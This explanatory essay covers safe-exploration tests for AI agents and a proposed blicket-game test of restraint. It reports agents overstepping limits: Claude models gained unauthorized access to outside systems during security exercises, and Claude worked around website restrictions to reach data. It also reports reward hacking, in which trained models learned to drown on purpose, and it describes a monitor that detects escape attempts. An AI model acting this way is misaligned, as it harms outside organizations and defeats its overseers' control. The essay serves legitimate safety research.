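*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid games from 2017, includes one designed to test safe exploration. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these games into text for language models. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but didn't mention the aim or any danger.

In the safe-exploration game, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 points (a perfect score is about 45). These scores show good navigation but are weak evidence of safe exploration, because the models could often tell what the symbols on the grid stood for, and an agent that already knows where the water is doesn't have to discover the danger.

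Another game tests whether the agent avoids irreversible side effects. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and some pushes leave the box where it can't be moved back. This affects a hidden score but not the score the agent sees. All four models averaged 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden score than on the visible one, out of a possible 45 or so, which suggests that they often left the box stuck. Çağatan and Zhao put less weight on this gap than on those in other games.

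An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. One game has a square that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent neither avoids nor disables it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41 points on the hidden score, roughly the maximum, because it mistook the square, marked "I", for an item to collect and walked into it.

The researchers also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by rewarding them for their visible scores. On the island, models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. Both the water and the goal end the game, and every step deducts a point, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering without finding the goal. The largest model learned to reach the goal reliably in only one of its three training runs.

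In another game, the trained models behaved unsafely because they explored too little. The game has a shortcut through a forbidden square, with a penalty that applies only when a supervisor is present. The models settled on the shortcut before finding the safe route. Prompting them to consider unexplored areas delayed this but didn't prevent it.

### Were the real incidents experiments?

A playground protects other people only if the agent can't get out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed the instructions would have thought its actions could have no real consequences.

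That belief doesn't fully explain what happened. Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

In a separate security test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In all these exercises, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

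Milder cases have occurred on ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact and has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

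Trying something on a website to see whether it works is an intervention, and the agent may learn from the result. But an agent that wants to understand the site could take exactly the same action as an agent that wants a file from it. A faithful copy of the site should suit the experimenting agent just as well, whereas a copy without the file would be useless to the agent that wants the file. The experimenting agent should also keep testing until it understands how the site works, while the other should stop once it has the file.

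By this standard, the incidents look more like goal-seeking. Anthropic reports that, in the four security cases, the models kept trying to solve the exercise except when they tried to abandon the task. Submitting a form and getting at restricted data also sound more like ways to finish a job than to learn about a website. Still, Anthropic hasn't reported offering the models a harmless copy, and its descriptions of the website cases are deliberately brief, so this is a judgment about the general pattern.

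The remedy depends on why the agent does damage. An agent that does damage out of curiosity needs a safe place to explore and a rule that weighs harm against information. Neither would help much with an agent that does damage to finish a task, because it isn't looking for information. That agent has to learn to respect restrictions and to report when it can't finish. Making it less curious could even backfire if it stopped checking whether the system it was working on was real.

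Some precautions work in both cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors an agent much as a parent supervises a child. It checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it can take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What a child-style test would need

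A blicket game could measure restraint if it had risky objects, irreversible actions, and a way for the agent to ask for help or stop. Nobody seems to have built one yet, but building one would require only small changes to the three-object game.

Suppose each object has either a circle or a cross on it, and one in ten objects with a cross will permanently break the machine. The agent first sees records of other machines and can work out from them that crosses are dangerous. The marks should have no meaning outside the game, because a language model already knows that lava and frayed wires are dangerous.

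Now suppose A has lit the machine, C has not, and B has a cross. Only two rules are left, "only A" and "A or B". To tell them apart, the agent has to put B on the machine without A, which would give it 1 bit of information. If the machine is worth 20 bits, the expected harm is 2 bits, so the agent shouldn't run the test. It can stop and answer that it doesn't know whether B is a blicket.

The agent could also ask the experimenter whether B in particular is safe. Nine times out of ten the answer will be yes, and the agent can then test B without risk. The question is therefore worth 0.9 bits, and the agent should ask it if the penalty for asking is smaller than that.

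Researchers would need several versions of the game to tell restraint from general timidity:

| Version | What a careful experimenter would do | What a different choice would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A safe test and a risky test are equally informative | Run the safe test | The agent ignores harm |
| Only a risky test would settle the question | Ask, or stop and say that it doesn't know | The agent puts a complete answer ahead of avoiding harm |
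| An object is unfamiliar, but nothing suggests that it is dangerous | Test it | The agent is too cautious and may fall into a learning trap |
| A spare copy of the machine is available, and breaking it doesn't matter | Test the risky object on the copy | The agent doesn't look for safer ways to learn |
| The agent earns a large reward if the real machine lights up | Behave as before | Its restraint gives way when it has a goal |

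The score should list information gained, damage done and questions asked separately, because an agent that never touched anything would get the highest score on a single measure of safety. Children could play the same game for stickers, which would show whether four-year-olds who willingly lose two stickers become more careful when one mistake ends the game.

Researchers should also tell some agents that the machine is real and others that it is a simulation. An agent that is careful only with real machines has to know whether it is using one, and in the four security incidents, the instructions were wrong about that.
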